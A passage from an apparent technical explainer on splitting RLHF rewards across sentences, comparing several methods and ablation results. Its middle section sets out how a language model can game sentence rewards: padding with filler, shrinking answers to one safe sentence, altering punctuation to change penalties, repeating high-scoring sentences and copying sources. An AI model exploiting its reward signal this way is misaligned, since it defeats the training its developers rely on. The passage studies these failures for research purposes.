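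This may not matter much for training. Chen and colleagues use the shares to scale the whole response's advantage at each token and clip the result. The response's reward determines whether its tokens become more or less likely, and the shares determine by how much. Making larger changes to the probabilities of the sentences that affect the reward most could make training more efficient. False sentences can still become less likely if they tend to appear in responses with low rewards.

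The guarantee about the average update does not hold for SCAR or S2T-RLHF when a token's advantage counts only its own share and later ones. In both methods, an early sentence's share depends on what the model writes afterwards, so leaving that share out of later tokens' advantages can bias the update. Training with the shares can therefore have a different effect from training with the original reward, even though the total is the same.

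### How a language model can game sentence rewards

A language model in training can raise its reward by exploiting the scoring rule instead of writing better answers, a problem known as *reward hacking*. The most effective exploit depends on how the sentence scores are combined. The table shows two ways of changing a response with sentence scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3.

| Response | Sum | Average | Minimum |
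|---|---|---|---|
| Original three sentences | 2.1 | 0.70 | 0.3 |
| Original plus three filler sentences scoring 0.9 | 4.8 | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| First sentence only | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

Summing positive sentence scores favours padding, because every extra sentence raises the reward. If the reward is the minimum score, an extra sentence can never raise it, so the safest response is one short, uncontroversial sentence. With the average, a model can raise the reward either by adding better sentences to offset a bad one or by deleting the bad one.

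Allowing negative scores reduces the incentive to pad but doesn't remove it. With Wu and colleagues' weights, a true but irrelevant sentence gets 0.5 for its facts and loses 0.3 for irrelevance, for a net gain of 0.2. If the sentence contains a comma, it counts as two sub-sentences and loses 0.6, for a net loss of 0.1. The language model can therefore change its reward by changing its punctuation.

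Wu and colleagues observed something close to padding when they removed one reward model at a time. These results are for the development questions.

| Rewards used | Average length | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 96.69 | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.13 |
| All three | 101.76 | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.29 |
| Without relevance | 179.31 | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.52 |
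| Without facts | 78.08 | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.18 |
| Without completeness | 93.92 | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.61 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied large amounts of text from the source passages. Its answers were 76% longer than with all three rewards, its completeness score nearly tripled, and its ROUGE score fell well below the starting model's. The completeness reward also favoured copying, so we can't attribute the extra length to summing the sentence rewards alone. Without the factual reward, the model gave short, direct answers with many hallucinations.

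None of these runs used a minimum, but a related result shows how penalizing bad sentences can lead a model to cut useful content. On the test questions, raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 reduced the average length from 98.66 to 74.92. The completeness score fell from 0.139 to −0.231, and the share of sentences without a factual error fell from 0.816 to 0.760.

Inferred scores probably have more flaws that a language model can exploit than scores from a scorer trained on gold labels. FRACTAL scores each sentence without its neighbours, so a model could repeat one high-scoring sentence and collect the reward each time. Its scores on QA-Feedback also rely heavily on similarity to the source passages, which could reward copying. Makhija and colleagues do not report how long or repetitive the answers in their trials were, so it is unclear whether either happened.

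The AlpacaEval results hint at a length effect. Length control lowered the sentence-trained model's win rate against the response-trained model and raised it against the token-trained model, which suggests that the token-trained model wrote the longest answers and the response-trained model the shortest. The token-level reward model sums a score for every token, so longer answers can accumulate more reward. The sentence-level model's weights sum to 1, however, so padding alone does not explain why its answers would be longer than the response-trained model's.

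Dividing a fixed reward among a response's sentences removes the direct incentive to pad. Adding ten sentences divides the same total into smaller shares, and the total rises only if the reward model prefers the longer response. But the method is still subject to every fault of that reward model, and with more efficient training the policy can learn to exploit those faults faster.

The drift penalty limits this by keeping the language model's output close to the kind of text the reward model learned from. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the full method reached the highest reward, followed by token-only division, sentence-only division and ordinary RLHF. The higher a model's reward, the further it had drifted from the starting model, so some of the extra reward may come from optimising further against the reward model rather than from better answers.
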